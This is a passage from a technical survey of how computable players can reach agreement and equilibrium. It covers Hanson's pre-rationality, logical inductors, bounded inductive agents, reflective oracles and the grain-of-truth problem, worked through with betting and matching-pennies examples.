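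Aaronson also needed to rule out trivial agreement, since two programs that ignore their evidence and always return 1/2 agree at once. He requires that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees everything the players knew and every message they sent, could do only negligibly better than chance at telling them from perfect Bayesians. Programs can meet this requirement with a number of subroutine calls that does not depend on n, but that number grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is itself a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical but expects that others could improve it considerably.

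Assuming that the second subroutine is available leaves out part of the difficulty that player programs face. If the quantity is a remote digit of π, it is the same in every state, and all the work of computing it happens within a single call to the subroutine. The model also requires each player to reason about the possible contents of the other's memory. Aaronson asks whether a brain that stores n bits wouldn't need more than n bits to consider all the states that it and another such brain could be in. He leaves this open, noting that only a small part of anyone's memory is relevant to a given topic.

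Aaronson took his results to direct attention back to the common prior, and to the question of what could make two priors differ.

### Where different priors come from

In the usual models, every player knows every player's prior for certain. A player therefore can't have a probability for having received some other prior, and so can't reason about where priors come from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds a "pre-prior" for each player, which is a probability distribution over the facts and over the priors that the players might be given. The players' pre-priors may differ. Hanson requires only that each player's prior follow from that player's own pre-prior by conditioning on who received which prior. For program A and an event E, this means that

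q(E | A receives p and B receives p′) = p(E),

where q is A's pre-prior. He calls the condition pre-rationality.

Let A's prior for heads again be 0.5 and B's 0.2. The condition requires A's pre-prior to give heads a probability of 0.5 given the actual priors, and 0.2 given that the two programs had received each other's priors. So A must believe that its own prior would have been lower only in circumstances where heads was less likely. A cannot think that a swap would have had nothing to do with the coin, because the two probabilities would then have to be equal. Once A's own prior is given, A learns nothing more about the coin from B's prior. B must instead treat B's prior as the informative one. Two such programs therefore disagree about how their priors arose, as well as about the coin.

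Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data. One thinks the universe is finite and the other thinks it is infinite. If both accept that their leanings came from genes inherited in the usual way, pre-rationality requires them to have the same prior, because Mendel's rules apply equally to both and have no connection with the size of the universe.

Programs are a good test of the argument because programmers can often report exactly how they chose a prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an example by Wei Dai in which a programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will assign heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 on other coins. The robot knows how its prior was chosen, and its beliefs violate no axiom of probability. But it is not pre-rational, because the programmer's toss has no bearing on the other coins. The essay supports both Hanson's intuition that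 something is wrong with the robot and Dai's complaint that the pre-rationality condition does not specify what the robot should believe instead.

Other authors have reasons for the priors they choose. Suppose B's author picked 0.2 because the coin had landed heads in 20 of 100 earlier tosses, while A's author had no data. A should then learn something from B's prior, but pre-rationality rules this out. The fault lies with B's author, who built the data into B's prior. Hanson holds that differences in information belong in the players' evidence instead. If B's author had given B the same prior as A and entered the 100 tosses as evidence, B could have told A about them, and Aumann's theorem would have applied.

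The condition is least convincing when the programmer might have been careless. Suppose A might have been written by a programmer who gave a particular lottery ticket a 0.9 chance of winning. For A to be pre-rational, its pre-prior must also give the ticket a 0.9 chance if that programmer wrote the code. Dai objected that pre-rationality in effect assumes a rational creator. In a reply quoted in the essay, Hanson said the point is to take account of information about how one was created, whatever the creator was like. On this reading, a program becomes pre-rational only after it has learned about its origins and corrected for them. The essay gives the example of a program that restores its stored probabilities when it finds evidence that a cosmic ray has altered them. That repair is easy to describe because an earlier, undamaged set of probabilities exists, but Hanson's paper gives no general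 rule for such corrections.

A pre-prior would also have to be part of a program's code, so somebody would have to choose it. If two programmers consider themselves equally well placed, Hanson's argument therefore gives them a reason to build in the same prior, but it does not specify which one. When two people's priors differ, Aaronson notes, one can try to trace the difference back to a time before the first influence that separated them, but a program's beliefs have no such history before its code.

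### Betting on a digit of π

The theorems about agreement also assume that each player is coherent. In 1967 Leonard Savage raised a problem with this assumption, although his own theory relied on it. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate it to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize.

If one statement implies another, a coherent player must consider the second at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a coherent player must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a player's beliefs about arithmetic are complete from the start, so thinking longer could never change them.

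Ian Hacking replied in the same year that probabilities need only fit what a person actually knows, not everything that follows from it. This changes what one can conclude from a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose there is a ticket for each of the ten values the digit could have, and the right ticket pays a dollar. If Ann buys all ten at 12 cents each, she loses 20 cents whatever the digit is, and she could have known this without calculating the digit. If she pays 10 cents for the ticket on 7 and the digit is 3, she was also certain to lose, but she could have known this only by calculating the digit. On Hacking's view, only the 12-cent prices are irrational.

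This allows sensible prices but also some strange ones. Ann could pay 99 cents for the ticket on 9 and a ninth of a cent for each of the others. Her prices add up to a dollar, so nobody who doesn't know the digit can be sure of profiting from her. The problem with her prices becomes clear only over many digits, when her favourite keeps failing to appear.

### Why coherence in the limit is too weak

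No program that answers every query can be fully coherent about arithmetic, as the earlier example of the program S showed, so programs cannot avoid Hacking's relaxation. At best, a program's successive estimates can become coherent in the limit.

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) explain why coherence in the limit isn't enough. Let f be a slow program that returns 0, returns 1 or runs forever, depending on its input. A series of estimates may give probability 1 to both "f returns 0 on input 50" and "f returns 1 on input 50" until the calculation finishes, and be corrected only then. Such estimates are coherent in the limit but useless while the question is open.

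Their remedy concerns whole sequences of statements. A sequence is quickly computable if some program can write down its n-th statement in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If three such sequences are chosen so that, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of the three n-th statements is true, then the estimates made at stage n for those statements must add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows. This requirement applies even though the proofs may be far too long for anybody to have found by stage n.

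Other kinds of consistency follow from this condition. If the n-th statements of two sequences are provably equivalent, each forms an exclusive pair with the negation of the first statement. The estimates for each pair must add up to nearly 1, and both pairs contain the same negation, so the difference between the estimates for the two equivalent statements must approach zero. *Inductive Coherence* also describes an algorithm that meets the condition. But the condition concerns only how the probabilities of related statements fit together, so it does not require "the n-th digit of π is a 7" to have a probability of about one tenth.

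### Prices that no fast trader can beat

*Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues also published in 2016, replaces such lists of conditions with a single condition. It treats a program's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the program announces the prices at which it will buy and sell shares, while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

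The traders are also programs, and each one computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders may depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Each way of making the statements true or false gives a value to everything a trader has bought and sold. Only those compatible with the theorems proved so far count, and compatibility here covers only simple logical connections such as "and" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit, such as a loss of ten dollars, but rise without limit as the days pass. The program is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices. This criterion restricts what the bookmaker can calculate, whereas Hacking restricted what a bettor must know.

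Let g be a program that always returns 0, 1 or 2, but whose running time doubles each time its input rises by one. Suppose that on infinitely many days n, the prices of "g(n) = 0", "g(n) = 1" and "g(n) = 2" add up to only 90 cents. A trader can then buy one share of each, wait until somebody has run g(n), collect a dollar, and repeat. It never risks more than 90 cents at a time, and its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't allow this, so as n grows, the total of the three prices on day n must approach a dollar, long before anyone has computed g(n).

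The same reasoning covers digits of π. If the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" kept returning to 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling shares on those days, since it would pay out on only about a tenth of them, as long as it kept its stakes small enough to survive losing streaks. The price therefore settles near 10 cents, provided no fast method can pick out digits that are 7 more or less than a tenth of the time.

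### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm has every trader's code, so it can compute what each would order at any price. In a simple case, a single trader deals in shares of a single statement. It buys one share at 40 cents or less and sells one at 60 cents or more, with its order changing steadily in between. The algorithm announces a price of 50 cents, at which the trader orders nothing and cannot gain. It would announce one dollar, the most a share could be worth, if the trader bought at every price, and zero if the trader sold at every price.

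When there are many statements, the price of one can affect the orders for another. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist as long as the orders vary continuously, and the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices that are close enough. These prices limit the traders' combined gain on day n to at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the open questions turn out, so their gains over all days add up to at most a dollar.

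There are infinitely many traders, and no general way to tell which of them will limit their own losses. The algorithm therefore makes a copy of every trader for each possible budget of 1, 2, 3 or more dollars, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could take its losses past its budget. It then combines the copies into one large firm, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The weights keep the total that all the copies could lose to two dollars. (Trader k joins on day k, so the algorithm runs only finitely many each day.)

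Suppose some trader exploited these prices. One of its copies has a budget large enough never to restrict its trades, so that copy's profits are unlimited. They remain unlimited after being scaled down by the copy's weight, and the other copies can lose at most two dollars in total, so the firm's profits would also be unlimited. But the algorithm sets the prices so that the firm can never gain more than one dollar, so no trader can exploit them.

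Statements about the inductor's own prices need no special treatment. Let Sₙ be a program that looks up the day-n price of "Sₙ returns 1" and returns 1 if that price is at most 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. A trader that could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would profit at any price. Because orders must be continuous, no trader can do this, and the prices of these statements approach 50 cents so closely that no trader can profit from knowing which side they are on. The inductor remains very uncertain about the output, as the earlier proof requires of any program that always answers, but its beliefs about its own prices become accurate.

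### What a logical inductor lacks

In the limit, the prices are coherent, give positive probability to every computable sequence of observations, and are at least as good as Solomonoff's prior. But no program can compute the limit, for the reasons that applied to Solomonoff's prior and to Putnam's sequence. A program can satisfy the criterion of logical induction, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not count against that criterion, though the principle did count against requiring programs to be fully coherent.

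A program in a game has to move by a certain round, but the criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. One could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues say their bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor, and they call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes most of its computing time and cannot choose which questions to work on.

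*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives neither a usable estimate of how much computation a task needs nor an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner could do. A designer could not use the theory to determine whether a player program could predict its opponent within an hour.

Two logical inductors that use the same axioms and receive the same proofs end up agreeing about every statement the axioms settle. Until then they may disagree about a digit of π, for example, and this dispute fits Hanson's description because neither has evidence that the other lacks. The criterion allows them to differ forever on statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, much like two coherent players with different priors.

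### From prices to choices

A player could use a logical inductor's prices to calculate the expected payoff of each move. But the market gets evidence about a move only when somebody makes it. If the program never makes a particular move, any statement of the form "if I make this move, I will get nothing" is trivially true, and a bad price for the move may never be corrected. One fix is to choose at random occasionally. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, did not want rationality to require randomness, and applied a related test directly to choices.

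Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it picks one of finitely many options, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
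- If a hypothesis endlessly often promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. In those tests, the hypothesis's total shortfall against its promises must grow without limit.

In a version of Savage's bet, the agent can take a sure payment x, which changes from round to round, or an option that pays 1 or 0 depending on a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. Because this promise is always met, the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average and its record keeps improving, so the estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49. Hypotheses that promise amounts closer to 0.5 raise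 this lower bound to 0.5 in the limit. The first condition requires the agent to earn what it estimates. To do so, the agent must take the sure payment when x is above 0.5 and bet on the digit when x is below 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, but it never has to calculate the digit.

The theory also covers a choice that is contradictory for an idealised player. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, faced with this choice, picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would know which option it would pick, and would then prefer the other. A BRIA has a hypothesis that recommends the first option and promises 1/2, which is always accurate, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average. The agent settles on the first option because the second pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, and the theory ignores what the second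 would have paid otherwise.

To build a BRIA, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth, and the winner makes the agent's choice. The winner pays what it promised and keeps the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money, but every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, so even a discredited one eventually gets another test. But the sum of all allowances in a round shrinks towards zero, and so does the amount by which the agent can overestimate its reward.

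A BRIA must run slightly longer than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could run the agent, recommend an option the agent is not about to choose, and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis. The program D used the same trick in matching pennies, and it has the same consequence as Nachbar's theorem. If Ann's and Bob's programs each cover every hypothesis up to the same time limit, no hypothesis on either side has time to fully simulate the opponent.

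When two BRIAs play a game repeatedly, their play can settle close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee with a single definite move. In the prisoner's dilemma this includes mutual cooperation, even though each program tries to maximize only its payoff in the current round. Cooperation can emerge, for example, if both programs happen to test defection in the same rounds and do so less and less often. Each then finds that defecting yields only the mutual-defection payoff, and the hypotheses that predicted more lose their money. The theory does not require the programs to coordinate their tests in this way, and other pairs of BRIAs will mostly defect.

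The guarantee is much weaker in matching pennies. Neither heads nor tails guarantees Ann a win, and the theorem allows a pair of BRIAs in which she wins only one round in a hundred. She could expect to win half the rounds by tossing a coin that Bob's program cannot predict, but the criterion does not require her to do so. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of a BRIA's moves converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, and whether a stronger criterion could also make its estimates coherent.

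## Programs that predict each other through a shared oracle, 2015 to 2025

A BRIA needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, so two equally fast BRIAs can't fully simulate each other. Stronger machines don't remove this problem if both players have them. Suppose Ann's and Bob's programs can both consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether an ordinary program will halt. Each could predict any ordinary program but in general not the other player's, because a program that consults the oracle is no longer ordinary. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, proposed a different device, which answers questions about programs that may consult it.

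### What the oracle must answer

A query consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may send queries of its own. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every query:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
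- In all other cases it may answer yes, answer no, or pick an answer at random with any probabilities.

If M always returns 0 or 1, the last rule applies only when the probability of 1 is exactly p. If M may run forever, the rule can apply to a range of thresholds. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, but it can give either answer for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5.

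Random answers keep the oracle consistent even when a program is written to contradict it. Let L be a program that asks the oracle whether L itself returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability y, L returns 1 with probability 1 − y. If 1 − y were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, but then L would always return 0. If 1 − y were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, but then L would always return 1. So y must be 1/2, which the oracle's rules allow. The program D defeated a universal best responder in much the same way, but only because the best responder had to return the same move every time it ran.

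With a reflective oracle, a player program can have beliefs about any program, including programs that have beliefs about that player. To estimate the probability that a program M returns 1, the player queries the oracle about a series of thresholds, each of which halves the remaining range, as in the earlier comparisons with coin tosses. Player A can form a belief about player B's belief by querying the oracle about a program that runs B and returns 1 if B's probability for heads is above one half.

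A program that uses the oracle in this way assigns probability 1 to the correct output of every ordinary program that halts. It can therefore separate the earlier sets Y and Z. No ordinary program that always halts can separate them, so no ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers.

### Matching pennies and Nash equilibrium

Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails. Ann's program queries the oracle about whether Bob's program returns heads with probability greater than 1/2. It returns heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bob's program makes the same query about Ann's, but returns tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Let a and b be the probabilities that Ann's and Bob's programs, respectively, return heads.

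1. Suppose b is above 1/2. Ann always receives yes, so a = 1. Bob then also always receives yes, so b = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose b is below 1/2. Ann always receives no, so a = 0. Bob then always receives no, so b = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So b = 1/2. If a were above 1/2, Bob would always receive yes and b would be 0. If a were below 1/2, b would be 1. So a = 1/2 as well.

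Both programs play the game's only Nash equilibrium, with the oracle as their only source of randomness. The oracle draws each answer separately, even when two programs send the same query. If it gave the same random answer to identical queries, Bob could repeat Ann's query and find out which side she was about to show.

For other payoffs, each player queries the oracle about a program that compares the player's two actions. Ann's comparison program runs Bob's program to get his move, then calculates her payoffs u₁ from action 1 and u₀ from action 0, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which on average is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. Ann's program queries the oracle on whether the comparison program returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

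Suppose Ann gets 1 if both show heads, 0.5 if both show tails and nothing otherwise, while Bob gets 1 if the coins differ and nothing otherwise. If Bob shows heads with probability b, heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 0.5 × (1 − b), so her comparison program returns 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75b. This equals 1/2 only when b is 1/3. By the same reasoning as before, Ann must show heads half the time and Bob a third of the time, so the oracle can't always toss a fair coin when it is free to choose.

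Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, programs of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their queries satisfy its rules. The rules require the oracle to recommend the better action whenever one is better, and allow any mixture when the two are equally good, which are the same conditions a best response must meet. With more than two actions, a program can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on. Ann's program also doesn't need a specification of which parts of its surroundings are players, because Bob's program is part of the larger program that describes what will happen.

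### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses two infinite tables. The first gives, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The second gives, for every program at every stage of its calculation, the probability that it will return 1. From any such pair of tables, one can make a new pair:

1. The new probability of yes for a query about M and p is 1 if the old second table gives M a probability above p, and 0 if it gives one below p. If the two are equal, it may be any number from 0 to 1.
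2. The new probability for a program comes from looking one step ahead. If the program has halted, it is 1 or 0, depending on the output. If the next step is an ordinary one, the program takes the old probability for the stage it reaches. If the next step is a coin toss or a query, it takes the average over the possible results, with the old first table giving the chance of yes.

If these steps can turn a pair into itself, the pair's first table is a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires, among other things, that the average of any two permitted new pairs is also permitted, so the oracle must be free to randomise. If it had to answer a definite yes or no in a tie, both answers would be permitted but their average would not. This restriction would rule out the only solution for L, which is to answer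 yes with probability 1/2.

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for finite sets of queries, which finds an oracle by finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. Each query becomes a player whose probability of choosing action 1 is the oracle's probability of answering yes. If a program can consult the oracle up to B times, the game also needs, for each query, B copies of that player to supply independent answers and B more players who play a variant of matching pennies against the copies to keep the copies' probabilities correct. Ten queries and three calls per program therefore require 70 players.

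### Approaching the oracle by trial and error

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Kakutani's theorem does not show how to find an oracle, but their algorithm lists all queries and builds one in stages. At stage k it has a guess for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks whether what they have returned so far breaks any of the oracle's rules. If not, it adds another query and refines the earlier guesses slightly. If no extension of its guesses passes the check, it goes back and tries different guesses.

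Suppose the algorithm first guesses that the oracle never answers yes to L's query. This guess passes until L has had enough steps to return 1. The algorithm then finds that the oracle should have answered yes, and it has to backtrack.

Each stage has only finitely many possible guesses, so the algorithm can return to it only finitely often. The algorithm also can't run out of guesses, because the rounded answers of a true reflective oracle pass every check. The guess at each stage therefore eventually stops changing, and the guesses approach a reflective oracle.

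The result also implies that no program for deciding which programs halt works with every reflective oracle. Suppose one did. It could then be used to calculate the answers of the limit-computable oracle to any accuracy, instead of asking for them. A version of L could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite. This version would use no randomness, so the oracle's answer about it would have to be a definite yes or no, and would be wrong.

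### A class of strategies that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth condition is hard to meet because the priors must cover the players' best responses to those same priors. Leike and colleagues begin with a small example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until somebody defects, and defects from then on. If Ann is sure that Bob uses one of these strategies, her best response is to cooperate until he seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is another strategy of the same kind. If tit-for-tat is added to the list, the list no longer contains every best response. A best response may then be to cooperate after a defection to see whether the opponent will cooperate too, and no strategy on the list tests the opponent in this way.

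Their large class contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of one fixed reflective oracle. It includes all computable strategies, since a program need not use the oracle. The class can also be listed in full by listing every program. An ordinary program cannot list exactly the programs that always return a move, but the oracle removes the need to leave out the others. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle's answers about it assign the missing probability to one move or the other, which completes the strategy.

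Suppose Ann gives the k-th strategy on the list a prior probability of 1/2ᵏ. To forecast Bob's next move, her program updates these weights on his moves so far and takes the weighted average of the strategies' forecasts. The oracle gives the program every number it needs to any accuracy, and the program can ignore strategies so far down the list that they barely change the average. A program with the oracle can therefore calculate this forecast and can also show heads with exactly the forecast probability, so Ann's prior about Bob is itself a strategy on the list.

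Her best response is also on the list. Her program can estimate the value of each move to any desired accuracy, because discounting limits how much the distant future can matter. As before, no estimate can reveal an exact tie, but the program does not need to detect one. It can query the oracle about a program that compares the moves and accept the answer, since any answer will do if the moves are equally good. A best response that never randomizes also always exists, but typically no program with the oracle can compute it.

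### Learning in a known game

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, work this out in full for Kalai and Lehrer's setting in a paper dated 2024 that appeared in 2025. The paper notes that the 2016 paper had claimed the result without proving it. If all players have such priors about each other and always best respond, then for any margin ε, their play eventually becomes almost indistinguishable from that of an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. Players don't need to know each other's payoffs or that the others are rational. The 2016 paper had said that players must know they were all facing Bayesians.

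The newer paper also allows more than two actions, which requires a stricter oracle. When a program may run forever, the 2016 definition lets the oracle answer at random over a whole range of thresholds. Wyeth and colleagues instead require a single cutoff for each possible output. The oracle answers yes below the cutoff and no above it, and the cutoffs must sum to one. They prove that a limit-computable oracle of this kind exists. They also cover priors like Solomonoff's, whose weights a program can approximate only from below. To do this, they use a program that queries the oracle about the program's own forecasts. The resulting prior gives every strategy in the class at least some fixed fraction of the probability it should have.

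In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time, even though a player who best responds never has to randomise. To see why, suppose Bob uses a program modelled on Putnam's. In each round, it queries the oracle on whether Ann's forecast for heads is above 1/2, and it is certain to show tails if the forecast is above 1/2 and heads if it is below. This program is on Ann's list, so her forecasts must get ever closer to its true probabilities. But any forecast above or below 1/2 is wrong by more than 1/2. Her forecasts can therefore become accurate only if, from some round on, they are exactly 1/2 and the oracle picks Bob's moves at random.

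### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

Players who do not know the game may never learn to play it well, even if their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues use matching pennies again, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Ann repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads, so she wins two thirds of the rounds. She could win them all by always showing heads. But if she is patient and believes with probability above 1/3 that any departure from her pattern will bring a payoff of zero in every later round, she expects less than 2/3 per round from departing, so she keeps to the pattern. Bob wins a third of the rounds, and he keeps showing heads if he is patient and has a similar fear with probability above 2/3. Because neither departs, neither ever gets evidence that the fear is groundless.

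Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, makes players explore more. Ann's program picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, instead of averaging over all of them. It plays for a period as if that hypothesis were true, then updates the probabilities and picks again. If Ann gives the feared punishment a probability of 0.9, her program will ignore it in about a tenth of these periods and discover that no punishment follows. Each period must be long enough to cover most of the future that matters to her. If each round counts half as much as the one before, ten rounds cover all but about a thousandth of it. The periods grow longer over time.

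Suppose all players use Thompson sampling over every environment that a program with the oracle can produce. Then in any computable game, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches one. The players do not need to know they have opponents. Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller proof and show that the strategies are limit-computable.

The guarantee is limited because it compares a player's strategy only with what is still possible. If departing from the pattern really brought zero payoffs forever, Ann's program would eventually depart from it. After that, every strategy would earn nothing, so hers would count as a best response. The players' beliefs about positions they never reach may also remain wrong.

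### How the class escapes the earlier theorems

The oracle class is learnable and contains best responses, so by Nachbar's theorem it can't also satisfy diversity. It includes the simple variants of each strategy, but Wyeth and colleagues show that it lacks some of the deterministic strategies that diversity requires. Those strategies use only moves that a given randomising strategy plays with substantial probability.

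In round t, their counterexample queries the oracle about the move of the t-th program in the list and makes the opposite move. If that program is deterministic, the two moves always differ. So every deterministic strategy in the class at some point makes a move that the counterexample gives probability zero.

This blocks Nachbar's proof at its last step. Ann's definite strategies still have "evil twins" in Bob's set, so none of them is a best response. But a randomising strategy can be a best response, because the definite strategies it mixes may lie outside the class, and Bob's prior doesn't need to cover strategies outside the class.

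Foster and Young's theorem relies on payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, which almost never allow exact ties such as the one at Ann's forecast of 200/401. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the payoffs in their model must be computable, which excludes almost all the real numbers that such a draw could produce. They add that the oracle can produce exact ties. Ann's forecast averages over all programs, including those that never return a move, and the oracle can complete those programs in a way that makes her forecast exactly 200/401.

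The reply avoids Foster and Young's theorem without refuting it. If the payoffs were drawn from a continuous distribution, exact ties would still almost certainly not occur for a fixed oracle and fixed priors. How much this matters depends on the players. A program that stores its payoffs to ten decimal places can only have computable payoffs, but a person's preferences may not come in such steps.

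### Whose oracle?

All these results assume that every player consults the same oracle. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet at the park or the station, and each gets 1 if they meet and nothing otherwise. Each program asks whether the other is more likely than not to go to the park, and goes there if the answer is yes. Three kinds of oracle obey the rules:

| Answer to both queries | What Ann and Bob do | Chance of meeting |
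|---|---|---|
| **Always yes** | Both go to the park | 1 |
| **Always no** | Both go to the station | 1 |
| **Yes half the time** | Each picks a place at random | 1/2 |

Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the programs play that equilibrium. The oracle therefore does not solve Binmore's problem of choosing between equilibria, because the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium is played. With the limit-computable oracle, the equilibrium depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the queries and tries its guesses, which has nothing to do with the game.

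If Ann's oracle always answers yes and Bob's always answers no, she will go to the park and he will go to the station. Each oracle is right about programs that consult it, but wrong about the other player. In a repeated game, Ann could learn that Bob always goes to the station, since that strategy is computable. But she may be unable to learn what a program with a different oracle does. An oracle may treat a program that never halts as if it returned 1 with some probability, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Other programs can find the digits of that number by asking the oracle whether it is above one threshold after another, and those digits can encode any sequence of moves. Bob may therefore play a sequence that no program can produce with Ann's oracle, and her prior may give that sequence probability zero.

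Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a common oracle for players in general. They suggest one is more plausible for members of the same culture or for the parts of a single mind. It is also natural when a program predicts only itself and its surroundings. Opponents who don't use an oracle cause no difficulty, as long as their strategies are in the class.

A designer who writes both programs could give them the same search algorithm, and their guesses would approach the same oracle. But the programs would have to run the algorithm for the same number of steps before each query. Otherwise one might be using a guess that the other has already rejected.

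### Finite versions

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes its solution as purely theoretical, but says that limit-computability suggests practical methods could follow. Limit-computability alone is of little help to a program that must move by a deadline, because the program has to act on its current guesses without knowing how good they are.

One can do better by limiting the programs the oracle has to cover. If they all stop within a fixed number of steps and their queries come from one finite list, Fallenstein and colleagues' conversion into a game applies. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will then produce suitable answers, at least approximately. A finite program can compute these answers in advance and store them in a table for the players to consult. This creates no contradiction, because the players' programs stop too soon to calculate the table themselves.

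The game is very large even when the programs are short. There are about 2.1 million strings of at most 20 binary digits. If each is a program that may consult the table three times, and the table covers only the threshold 1/2, the game has nearly 15 million players. The table must also treat the players alike, so the designer still has to choose one equilibrium for everybody.

### Populations of players who die and are replaced

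Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of learning agents, has proposed a way to avoid needing an oracle by changing whom the players face. In a mortal-population game, a very large population fills each player role. In every round, players are randomly grouped into separate games. Each player then dies with a small fixed probability, and a newborn with no experience replaces it.

When the population is in a steady state, the share of players with each kind of experience no longer changes. Each opponent Ann meets is then an independent random draw from the same population, and she will almost certainly never meet that opponent again. She only has to learn how often members of Bob's population show heads, which she can do by counting, rather than predict any particular program. Her prior therefore only has to cover the possible frequencies, and a simple computable prior can do that.

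Suppose each player in matching pennies survives a round with probability 0.9999. The average age is about 10,000 rounds, and only about 1 percent of players have lived through fewer than 100. If the Bobs showed heads in 60 percent of games, nearly all the Anns would have noticed and would show heads. Nearly all the Bobs would then have noticed and would show tails. In a steady state, both populations must therefore show heads close to half the time, even if every individual is a deterministic program.

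A fixed-point theorem again guarantees that a steady state exists under suitable conditions, but not that the population will reach it, and the frequencies might keep cycling. The proposal also makes the original problem easier, because strangers can't threaten, reward or learn about each other as players who meet repeatedly can. One could let each meeting last several rounds, which would make tit-for-tat possible within it, but the model still wouldn't cover a pair who play each other forever.

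### Programs that predict their own moves

Fallenstein and colleagues' programs choose by causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. When Ann's program compares two moves, it varies her move and holds Bob's program fixed. It therefore always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, even against an exact copy of itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies players that also have beliefs about their own moves. Each of a player's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the player itself, so the player's own move can be evidence about what another player will do. The player follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the move with the highest expected payoff, conditional on the player making that move.

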